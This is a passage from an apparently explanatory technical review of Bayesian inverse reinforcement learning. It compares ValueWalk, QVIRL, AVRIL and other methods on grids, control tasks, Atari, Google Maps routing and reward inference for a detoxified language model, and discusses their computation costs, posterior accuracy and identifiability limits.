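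Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk on square grids. They also built a version of PolicyWalk that uses Hamiltonian sampling but still plans for each reward, to separate the effect of longer moves from the effect of avoiding planning. The table gives the seconds each method needed per effective sample.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
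| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian sampling | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, drawing 1,000 effective samples would take PolicyWalk about 68 hours, the Hamiltonian version about 5 hours and ValueWalk 13 minutes. The Hamiltonian version's longer moves made sampling 13 times faster, and ValueWalk made it another 24 times faster by avoiding planning.

ValueWalk's computation time rose by only 8 percent between 36 and 144 states. Growth this slow cannot continue, because even a single Bellman step takes more work in a larger environment. Fixed overheads probably took up most of the time on such small grids, so the table gives little evidence about computation times with thousands of states.

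On the nine-state grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the rewards from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk in any state. The expert always headed for a terminal corner with a true reward of 10, but the posterior also allowed mildly negative rewards there, which a point estimate would miss. An expert will head for a terminal state with a negative reward if continuing would be worse, and in the samples the corner's reward was negative only when other rewards were negative too. Some of the distributions were strongly skewed, so no Gaussian could reproduce them.

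### Control tasks

In continuous environments, which have infinitely many Q-values, ValueWalk samples the weights of a neural network that computes them. The method evaluates the prior only at chosen transitions and omits the determinant, so the result only approximates the posterior.

Bajgar and colleagues tested this version on the same three control tasks as AVRIL. ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours, mostly on a graphics processor, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. The researchers kept ValueWalk's networks small. The one for the spacecraft-landing task had two layers of 24 units, or about 900 weights, compared with about 5,000 in AVRIL's Q-network.

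ValueWalk and AVRIL both came close to the expert's level with 15 demonstrations, but ValueWalk needed fewer. With more data, ValueWalk's predictions of unseen expert actions also became more accurate and more certain. AVRIL's predictions improved consistently only on the lander task. With one demonstration of that task, AVRIL gave the expert's actions an average log probability of about −10, equivalent to a probability of about 0.00005, even though there were only four possible actions.

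Bajgar and colleagues concluded that such a sampler is most useful as a reference for testing faster methods, and they then used it to test one of their own.

### A Gaussian distribution over Q-values

Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, replaces the sampling with variational inference. It fits a joint Gaussian distribution over the optimal Q-values and derives the distribution over rewards from it, whereas AVRIL fitted a distribution over rewards alongside a single Q-function.

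In continuous environments, a neural network takes a state and an action and returns a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. The covariance between two Q-values is

$$\text{Cov}(Q_i, Q_j) = \sigma_i\,\sigma_j\,k(e_i, e_j),$$

where $k$ is close to 1 if the embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$ are close together. On small grids, the program can store the means and covariances in a table.

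The covariances matter because Q-values tend to rise and fall together. If an expert is about to reach a goal of unknown worth, all the Q-values along the way share that uncertainty. For a transition with one known next state, the variance of the reward is

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_Q^2 - 2\gamma\,\text{Cov}(Q, V') + \gamma^2\sigma_{V'}^2,$$

where $V'$ is the value of the next state. Suppose $Q$ and $V'$ both have a standard deviation of 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If they are independent, the reward has a standard deviation of 6.7. If their correlation is 0.99, it is only 0.84.

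### Approximating the maximum

The value of the next state is the maximum of several uncertain Q-values, and the maximum of Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two Gaussian variables with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the mean of the maximum is exactly

$$\mu_1\Phi(\nu) + \mu_2\Phi(-\nu) + \omega\,\varphi(\nu), \qquad \nu = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\omega},$$

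where $\omega$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative probability and the density of a standard Gaussian. The variance has a similar formula. With more actions, the program finds the maximum of the first two, treats it as a Gaussian, compares it with the third, and so on.

For example, two independent Q-values with mean 5 and standard deviation 1 have a maximum with mean 5.56 and standard deviation 0.83. The maximum is above 5 on average because it is always the larger of the two values.

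Bajgar and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean. In this example it would give a mean of 5, which underestimates the value of the next state by 0.56 and overestimates the current reward by 0.51. The two rules agree when one action is clearly best. The simpler rule worked well in most cases, and they recommend starting with it when reimplementing the method.

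### Approximating the likelihood

The probability of an expert's action is now the average of the softmax over the Gaussian distribution of Q-values. This integral has no known closed form, so QVIRL approximates it with a formula from Lu, Ie and Sha (2020). Their paper, *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, used the formula to measure the uncertainty of predictions from image classifiers and similar networks.

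With two actions, the softmax depends only on the difference between the Q-values. Statisticians have long approximated its average by shrinking the mean difference according to its uncertainty. Lu and colleagues wrote the softmax for more actions as a combination of such pairwise comparisons and approximated each one separately. In the notation of IRL, this gives

$$P(a|s) \approx \left(\sum_{a'} \exp\left(-\frac{\beta(\mu_a - \mu_{a'})}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{3}{\pi^2}\beta^2\,\sigma_{aa'}^2}}\right)\right)^{-1},$$

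where $\sigma_{aa'}^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two Q-values.

Suppose going has a mean Q-value of 9 and staying has a mean of 8.1, each with a standard deviation of 3, and $\beta$ is 1. If the Q-values are independent, the probability of going is 0.59. If their correlation is 0.99, the probability is 0.71, almost the same as with no uncertainty, because an error that shifts both Q-values equally does not affect the choice.

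With three or more actions, the approximate probabilities may not sum to 1. Lu and colleagues correct this by dividing each one by the total, but QVIRL's formula omits this step. Bajgar and colleagues compared the formula with 10,000 random draws for two actions and found it reasonably accurate, though less so at low correlations. Training with random draws instead was slower and unstable.

### The training objective

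QVIRL adjusts its distribution to minimize

$$-\sum_{(s,a)} \log P(a|s) + \text{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,P(R)\big).$$

The first term is small if the Q-values predict the expert's actions, and the second keeps the implied rewards close to the prior. No step requires planning.

This objective can leave too much uncertainty because QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average likelihood over the plausible Q-values, whereas standard variational inference averages the logarithm of the likelihood. Suppose a state has two actions that both end the task, so that the Q-values equal the rewards, and each reward has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difference between the rewards then has a prior standard deviation of 1.41. If an expert with $\beta = 1$ chooses each action 500 times, the two rewards must be almost equal, and the true posterior for the difference has a standard deviation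 of about 0.06. But the prior already predicts an even split and has a KL divergence of zero from itself. It therefore minimizes QVIRL's objective, and the standard deviation stays at 1.41 however many evenly split choices the data contain.

An uneven split would shift the mean without forcing the spread towards zero. The main test of QVIRL's posterior was unlikely to reveal this problem because it used at most 25 expert actions on grids of 64 states.

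In continuous environments, the program can evaluate the KL term only on small batches of transitions. These batches include some transitions that the expert did not supply, such as those from the apprentice's trial runs, because the distribution would otherwise be trained only on states that the expert visited. The user must then choose the KL term's weight. Bajgar and colleagues criticized AVRIL's dependence on a similar setting but describe QVIRL as robust to the choice of weight.

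### Testing the posterior on small grids

To measure accuracy, Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random eight-by-eight grids. They drew each state's reward from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and gave the programs the same distribution as their prior. For each grid they simulated five short demonstrations with $\beta = 2$ and drew 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference. They gave AVRIL knowledge of the environment, which the original version lacks, and chose the constraint strength $\lambda$ that best matched the reference on ten other grids.

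| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Difference from ValueWalk's action predictions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The first row measures how far probability has to move, in units of reward, to turn one distribution into the other. By this measure and the next three, QVIRL is much more accurate than AVRIL.

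However, the interval test is weak. Because the prior matched how the rewards were generated, a program that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have covered 90 percent of the true rewards. Its average log density would have been about −2.52, only slightly below QVIRL's. With so few demonstrations, most rewards remain nearly as uncertain as before. QVIRL's result rules out serious overconfidence here, but does not show that its intervals stay accurate with more evidence. AVRIL did worse on both measures than its own prior.

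The last row of the table is also less favourable to QVIRL, whose predictions of the expert's actions put an average of 21 percent of the probability on different actions from ValueWalk's. This is not much better than AVRIL's 25 percent.

AVRIL's overconfidence comes from tying the reward distribution to a single Q-function. On a three-by-three grid with $\lambda = 0.2$, Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL gave five of the nine rewards standard deviations below 0.2, when they should have been between 40 and 64. At $\lambda = 0.5$, nearly all the standard deviations fell below 0.001, and at 0.1 the distribution was essentially the prior. QVIRL roughly matched the means and variances of the sampled rewards on this grid, but many of those rewards had skewed distributions, which its Gaussians could not reproduce.

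### Returns and worst cases

The same 100 grids show how well an apprentice does with each posterior. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the return of the best policy for the true reward. The "mean" apprentices maximize their average return over the posterior, and the "cautious" ones maximize their average return over its worst 10 percent of cases. For every apprentice, the worst cases in the last column come from ValueWalk's posterior.

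| Apprentice | Return under the true reward | Average return in the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100 | −4.1 |

QVIRL's mean apprentice came within 5 points of ValueWalk's under the true reward, which is good evidence that it learned from the demonstrations. AVRIL's mean apprentice did worse than a random policy.

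Cautious planning raised QVIRL's worst-case return by only 0.7, less than the standard error, and lowered its average return over ValueWalk's posterior from 106 to 90. (This average can exceed 100 because it covers rewards other than the true one.) ValueWalk's mean apprentice, which did not plan cautiously, had a better worst case than QVIRL's cautious apprentice. Bajgar and colleagues attribute the gap to the less accurate tails of QVIRL's posterior, which cautious planning depends on.

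The best policy for the true reward did badly in the worst cases because it passed through states that the demonstrations gave little information about. An apprentice that learns only from the demonstrations has reason to avoid such states, even if they turn out to be harmless.

QVIRL can support cautious decisions in a simple case. On a small grid where only one cell's reward was unknown, an apprentice could reach the goal through that cell or go around it. Under the mean reward, going through had a Q-value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going around. When the apprentice planned with the mean minus two standard deviations, the Q-value of going through fell to 2.7, so the apprentice went around.

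### Larger environments and choosing demonstrations

Bajgar and colleagues next tested QVIRL on the lander task and a highway simulator in which the program receives the positions and speeds of its own car and four others. Training took between 2 and 15 minutes on one processor core. QVIRL reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, IQ-Learn and plain copying of the expert's actions. The other methods reached that level with 15 demonstrations on the lander task and 3 on the highway, but their results still varied more between runs.

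They had no reference posterior for these tasks, so they tested the uncertainty estimates indirectly by using them to choose demonstrations. One of their selection rules, from *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), picks the starting state from which a demonstration should be most informative about the reward. Most such rules require a measure of uncertainty in the Q-values or the expert's policy, which AVRIL's single Q-function cannot express.

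On the random grids, each program could request up to 30 five-step demonstrations. QVIRL's apprentice improved almost as fast as ValueWalk's, while AVRIL's stopped improving after about ten requests. On the lander task, choosing demonstrations with QVIRL worked much better than choosing them at random. QVIRL's uncertainty estimates were therefore good enough to rank possible requests, though ranking does not require the intervals to have the right width.

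In all the main tests, QVIRL received the rationality coefficient $\beta$ that had generated the demonstrations, but a real expert's $\beta$ is unknown. In a separate test on grids, Bajgar and colleagues found that guessing $\beta$ slightly too low did less harm than guessing too high, and that a slightly low guess helped when there were few demonstrations. They suggest inferring $\beta$ along with the Q-values, as Choi and Kim did for taxi drivers.

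### Atari games from raw pixels

QVIRL's largest test used two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders. The program took four consecutive screen images of 84 by 84 pixels as input and learned from 20 demonstrations of each game by a near-optimal player. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders on one graphics processor.

| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score |
|---|---|---|
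| Copying the expert's actions | 19.1 | 597 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn, a strong method that returns only a point estimate, with differences within the standard errors. QVIRL also produced a distribution over rewards.

QVIRL was less overconfident than the other methods and gave unseen expert actions a higher likelihood, with log probabilities of −2.09 in Pong and −5.19 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn scored −12.43 and −8.99. But both games normally have six possible actions, so if these figures are averages per action, QVIRL did worse than uniform guessing, which would have scored −1.79.

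Bajgar and colleagues call QVIRL the first Bayesian IRL method to demonstrate training from raw pixels. The claim holds for Bayesian inference from ordinary demonstrations with a network trained end to end, but not for Bayesian reward learning from pixels in general. Bayesian REX, the method of *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, had already computed posteriors over rewards from Atari screen images in 2020, but it learned from rankings and froze its image-processing layers before sampling. QVIRL learns from the expert's actions alone and trains all its layers together with the posterior.

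QVIRL also relies on some knowledge of each game. Its prior treats two screens as similar if they match in small patches, movement or overall layout, and the researchers weighted each kind of similarity by hand, separately for Pong and Space Invaders.

Bayesian REX scored higher than QVIRL in Space Invaders, but its score came from a new player trained on the learned reward, so the two methods' scores are hard to compare. Earlier tests of predicted returns showed that Bayesian REX could badly overrate idle play. For Atari, Bajgar and colleagues report QVIRL's scores and action predictions, but no comparable test of its reward distribution.

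## What still limits full posteriors in large environments

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) applies IRL to a road network with 200 million states, about 10,000 times as many as in the San Francisco taxi study, but computes only a point estimate. The training data are 110 million routes that people took while navigating with Google Maps. As in the taxi studies, road segments are the states, turns are the actions, and each destination defines its own MDP.

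Worldwide, the program chose exactly the traveller's route 49.6 percent of the time. The baseline, which chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, did so 42.8 percent of the time, so the relative gain was about 16 percent. For mopeds and scooters, which the researchers could test in only nine metropolitan areas, the gain was about 24 percent.

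### How Google reduced the cost of planning

The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each one in parallel. They also shrank the maps by merging each segment that had only one exit, and so offered no choice, with the next segment. They split states with unusually many exits, because the computation reserves as much memory for every state as the state with the most exits needs. In a test, merging and splitting reduced the number of states from 124,000 to 85,000 and made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on accuracy.

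Two other changes concern the planning itself. The maximum entropy calculation normally starts at the destination and spreads outward by one move per sweep, so it needs at least as many sweeps as there are moves across the map. Starting from the value of the best route, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds quickly, made training 16 percent faster. The second change combined two models of the driver, who considers every route for the first $H$ moves and only the best one after that. With $H = 1$ this is the softmax over optimal Q-values that Bayesian IRL uses, and with no limit on $H$ it is maximum entropy. The most accurate setting, $H = 10$, also trained 70 percent faster than maximum entropy.

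Even with all these optimizations, the final model took 1.4 GPU-years to train. The table shows the percentage of car routes in the nine test areas that each method matched exactly. The hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7%.

| Method | Linear reward | Neural network plus a weight for every move |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian IRL, MAP estimate | 45.2 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 50.1 |
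| Combined model | 45.5 | 50.3 |

The MAP version of Bayesian IRL came within half a percentage point of the best method. The Bayesian likelihood therefore works well on big road networks, and planning for it is no harder than planning for its competitors. The richer reward made a much larger difference than the choice among the last three methods, but it has 360 million weights worldwide.

### What a distribution would add

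Gradient methods can learn from a few routes at a time. Google's program updated each region's reward after every batch of eight routes, so it never had to evaluate one fixed reward on all 110 million. A standard MCMC step requires that full evaluation because it compares how well two rewards explain the complete data. One step would therefore take about as much computation as the whole training run. At one GPU-year per step, the 20,000 steps that Choi and Kim ran on small grids would take 20,000 GPU-years. Using a smaller sample of routes would reduce the computation but also discard evidence.

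Variational inference avoids those steps but has to store a distribution over 360 million weights. Storing a mean and a variance for each weight takes 720 million numbers, while storing all the covariances would take about 65 quadrillion.

Leaving out the covariances can make the posterior badly overconfident. Suppose a driver always makes two moves in succession, so we can learn only their total reward from the trips. The prior gives each reward a standard deviation of 1, and the data fix the total to within about 0.1. Each reward still has a standard deviation of 0.71, because one can be higher if the other is lower. But the best-fitting pair of independent Gaussians, by the usual variational measure, has standard deviations of 0.10, about a seventh of the correct value.

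Inferring Q-values first, as ValueWalk and QVIRL do, is awkward on a road network because the Q-values depend on the destination. Barnes and colleagues ruled out learning a Q-function for this reason. In the San Francisco study, 1,396 destinations, 20,518 segments and three turns per segment would give about 86 million Q-values, all of which would have to be consistent with the same 20 reward weights. A sampler that proposed Q-values freely would almost never meet this constraint.

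### Nothing to check the posterior against

Bajgar and colleagues could measure QVIRL's errors on grids with 64 states because ValueWalk could sample the posterior there, which gave them a reference. They had no such reference for the spacecraft-landing task. ValueWalk had run on that task in 2024, but its version for continuous environments is also an approximation, so a difference between the two methods' results would not show which one was wrong.

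Predicting new expert actions is a poor substitute. In the two-state example, adding 1 to the reward in both states changes no prediction, so a program that put all its probability on the original reward would predict as well as one that correctly split it between the two rewards. Measuring the apprentice's return has the same weakness, since both rewards have the same best policy.

Researchers can also simulate experts with known rewards and count how often the program's intervals contain the true values. This is feasible in fairly large environments, because simulating 100 experts requires solving only 100 planning problems. But a program can pass this test by returning the prior, as the tests of QVIRL showed. Simulated experts also make the kind of mistakes that the softmax predicts, and real drivers may not.

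The lack of a reference posterior also makes it harder to design an approximation. In their ValueWalk paper, Bajgar and colleagues suggest sampling the posterior to learn its shape, such as the skew on their nine-state grid, before choosing a family of distributions for variational inference. The designer of an approximation for an Atari game has no such samples and has to guess which family fits.

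### Ambiguity that more data cannot remove

Some uncertainty would remain even if the observer knew the expert's policy exactly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much for a discounted version of the maximum entropy expert. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability, and any list of numbers $v(s)$, one for each state. Then

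$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

is a reward under which the expert follows $\pi$, and $v$ is the expert's value function. Every reward that explains the policy has this form. Demonstrations reveal $\pi$ but say nothing about $v$.

An environment with 1,000 states and 4 actions has 4,000 rewards to infer. The four action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy has only 3,000 independent values. The remaining 1,000 degrees of freedom in the rewards depend on the prior, however many demonstrations there are.

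In the two-state example, suppose the expert in A goes to B 71.1 percent of the time and $\beta$ is 1. The table gives two of the rewards that fit this behavior, one with $v$ equal to zero in both states and one with $v$ equal to 10 in B.

| | $v(B) = 0$ | $v(B) = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for going | −0.34 | −9.34 |
| Reward for staying | −1.24 | −1.24 |
| Reward per step in B | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of "go" at $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.711 | 0.711 |
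| Probability of "go" at $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.711 | 0.003 |

Under the second reward, the trip is very unpleasant, but a patient expert still finds B worth it. An observer who sees only the patient expert cannot tell the two rewards apart, but the difference would be obvious if the expert became less patient. Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. They also give conditions under which one environment is enough for a reward that depends only on the state.

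Collecting trips to many destinations does not replace the need for different environments when every move on a road map has its own weight and there is no discounting. Suppose the cost of every move onto a certain segment rises by 1 and the cost of every move off it falls by 1. A route that passes through the segment has the same total cost as before. If a trip starts or ends there, the costs of all its possible routes change by the same amount. Drivers therefore behave identically, whatever their destination. Google's map has 200 million segments, so there are about 200 million independent adjustments of this kind, and trips alone leave more than half of the 360 million dimensions undetermined. Google's model requires every move to have a cost of at least zero, which limits the size of the adjustments, and a penalty on large weights then favours one solution.

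Whether this matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues compare data sources by which changes to the reward leave the data the same, and uses of the reward by which changes leave the result the same. If a bridge closes, the adjustments above do no harm, because they don't change how the remaining routes compare. But if a new bridge opens, nobody has driven across it yet, so the planner has to compare its estimated cost with segment costs that could be shifted up or down. The choice of route may then depend on the prior.

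A posterior has to cover the whole set of equivalent rewards, but a point-estimate method can avoid this problem by choosing one of them. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to select a representative reward. Its guarantees on how fast the estimate improves with more data apply only to that reward.

More data can even make that set harder to sample. In the example of two successive moves, the posterior is about 14 times as wide in one direction as in the other. A random walk with steps small enough for the narrow direction needs about $14^2 \approx 200$ steps to cross the wide one. With 10,000 times as many trips, the narrow direction shrinks by a factor of 100 while the wide one stays the same, so the walk needs about 2 million steps. Sampling the total and the difference of the two rewards would solve this, but in a large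 environment someone would first have to find suitable combinations of rewards.

### Unknown transitions and unvisited states

The transition probabilities let an observer learn about places the expert avoids. Bajgar and colleagues tested this on a nine-state grid with an obstacle on the direct route to the goal. The expert always went around it. An observer who knows the direct route was available can conclude that the obstacle must be bad. AVRIL, which did not use the transition probabilities, never updated its estimate of the obstacle's reward, and that estimate was no lower than for most other cells. A version of AVRIL given the transition probabilities did not have this defect, while ValueWalk without them would have it.

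One remedy is to infer the transition probabilities too. Bajgar and colleagues describe a version of ValueWalk that proposes Q-values and transition probabilities together, multiplies the likelihood by the probability of each observed move, and adds a prior over the transitions. However, this greatly increases the number of unknowns. An environment with 144 states and 4 actions has 576 Q-values but 82,368 independent transition probabilities, unless the observer knows that most moves are impossible. In their experiments, Bajgar and colleagues avoided this by using known transitions on the grids and only the observed moves in the control tasks.

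Calculating rewards from observed moves is exact only if each action always has the same result. Suppose an action leads to states worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The correct calculation subtracts 4.5 from the Q-value to find the reward, but a program that has seen the action once subtracts either 0 or 9. Repeated observations average out some of this error but don't help with actions that nobody has taken. QVIRL therefore also trains on moves from outside the demonstrations, though in medicine these may be impossible to collect.

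For road networks, the map supplies the transitions, but mistakes in the map can look like preferences. Google's map of Nottingham marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable although posts blocked it. Barnes and colleagues found that their model had learned a large positive reward for the Nottingham road and a large negative reward for the Spokane one. These rewards improve the routes by correcting for the map's errors, but they don't reflect what drivers like. A posterior computed from the same map could still concentrate tightly around them.

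### Planning again to use the posterior

Once a program has the posterior, planning with the mean reward takes the least computation. It maximizes expected return and requires solving only one planning problem. Google's route finder plans the same way, but with a point estimate of the reward. It stores one reward for every move and prepares the map in advance so that it can answer requests quickly. Replacing the point estimate with a posterior mean would not slow it down.

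Choosing a route cautiously takes more computation. If the system kept 500 sampled rewards, it would need 500 prepared maps to find the best route under each. Even then, the safest route might not be among those 500. A route's penalty in its worst 10 percent of cases is not the sum of its segments' penalties in their own worst cases, because the segments may be bad under different rewards. Dijkstra's algorithm relies on adding up segment penalties, so it cannot find the safest route directly.

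Choosing which demonstration to request next can also require a lot of planning. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, limited this planning with a method called ActiveVaR. For each sampled reward and each state, it calculates how much value the robot would lose by following its current policy instead of the best one. It then requests a demonstration in the state where a high percentile of this loss, such as the 95th, is greatest. The robot can stop asking when that percentile is low enough in every state.

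ActiveVaR reuses the optimal values the sampler has already computed. The robot's policy is the same for every sampled reward, so one matrix inverse is enough to evaluate it under all of them. When the robot showed a trajectory and asked a person to mark the good and bad parts, one ActiveVaR iteration on an eight-by-eight grid took 0.01 seconds. An older method that estimated the information in each possible answer took 866 seconds, although it learned more from each query.

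These savings depend on having optimal values for each sample. AVRIL has only one Q-function, so Bajgar and colleagues had to sample rewards and run value iteration on each to choose demonstrations with it. They say this takes a lot of computation and is unsuitable for larger environments.

### Asking for demonstrations with a guarantee

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* aims for a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) policy, which has at most a $\delta$ probability, under the posterior, of losing more than $\varepsilon$ in expected return.

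The ideal request would reduce the expected loss most. To find it, a program would have to consider every answer the expert might give, compute a new posterior for each, and plan a new policy. On a grid with 100 states and 5 actions, there are 500 possible answers even if the expert demonstrates only one action. At five minutes per posterior, choosing one request would take about 42 hours.

The researchers therefore ask which demonstration would be most informative about the apprentice's mistakes. Measuring information about the total loss would not work. Suppose the apprentice can take a safe action worth 0 or choose between two others, one worth 50 and one worth −100, with no information about which is which. The safe action is best on average, and its loss compared with the best action is certain to be 50. A demonstration would add no information about that loss, so the program would not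 request one, even though one good demonstration could be worth 50.

Their method, PAC-EIG, compares the apprentice's action in each state with every alternative. It sorts each comparison into one of three classes: the apprentice's action is at least as good, it is worse by less than $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, or it is worse by at least that much. An error of $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ at every step adds up to a total loss of $\varepsilon$. The program then picks the starting state $s_0$ that maximizes

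$$I(\tau; E \mid s_0, D),$$

the information that a demonstration $\tau$ is expected to give about the classes $E$. It estimates this by simulating experts from the sampled Q-values, without computing any new posteriors.

The researchers proved that the expected number of requests needed to reach the PAC condition is at most

$$\frac{4\log 3\;|A|^3(|A|-1)^4|S|^2}{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)^2},$$

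where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The bound grows with the square of the number of states, and it is extremely loose. For 100 states, 5 actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, it comes to about 9 trillion requests. In a test with those settings, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states needed about 50. The researchers do not claim that the bound is tight. Its main value is to show that the method cannot get stuck.

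An older method, which selects demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, got stuck on a six-by-six grid with a "jail" cell that the expert could not leave. All actions in the jail are equally useless, so the expert chooses among them at random, and the method kept selecting the jail indefinitely. PAC-EIG led to an optimal policy within ten requests in all 16 random versions of the grid. On eight-by-eight grids where the expert could start anywhere, PAC-EIG did only about as well as ActiveVaR.

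Each experiment ran for 150 requests. Choosing a request took almost no time compared with sampling the posterior again afterwards, which took 5 seconds on the six-by-six grid, where only three rewards were unknown, and about 5 minutes on the ten-by-ten grid. A full run on the larger grid could therefore take more than 12 hours on a single processor thread.

The guarantee also assumes that the posterior is correct and that the transitions and $\beta$ are known. On the largest grid, the program kept 500 samples, so about 50 cover the worst 10 percent of cases. If a hospital wanted $\delta = 0.001$, 500 samples would probably include none from the worst 0.1 percent. Stricter guarantees therefore need more samples as well as more demonstrations.

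### Posteriors over the rewards of language models

A language model that writes 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{94}$ possible outputs, too many for any planner to list. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, nevertheless computed an approximate posterior over the reward behind such a model's behaviour. They trained a second version of a baseline model to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to infer that reward from both models' outputs.

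They made the problem much smaller in several ways. Each prompt is a state and the complete response is a single action, so no planning is needed. The responses are only 20 tokens long. As in Bayesian REX, the reward is a weighted sum of features from a frozen network, and the likelihood comes from rankings. Here the trained model's response always ranks above the baseline's response to the same prompt.

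Variational inference then fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. The program processes the data in rounds and uses the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

Bou and colleagues report that the posterior narrowed from round to round. When they trained the baseline model on the posterior mean, its toxicity fell about as much as when they trained it with the original classifier. This is good evidence that the mean captures much of the true reward, but because the training used only the mean, it does not test the distribution around it. The narrowing is only weak evidence that this distribution is accurate, because independent Gaussians can become too narrow when the weights are correlated, as in the road example.

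The simplifications also remove some of the ambiguity by assumption. For instance, the reward depends only on the response, so the model cannot represent a preference for different behaviour on different prompts unless the response reveals the difference. The simplifications also make the posterior much easier to check than most of those above. With a Gaussian prior and this likelihood, it is log-concave and so has a single peak, and evaluating a proposal requires no planning. A standard sampler could therefore provide the reference posterior that is missing for the Atari games.
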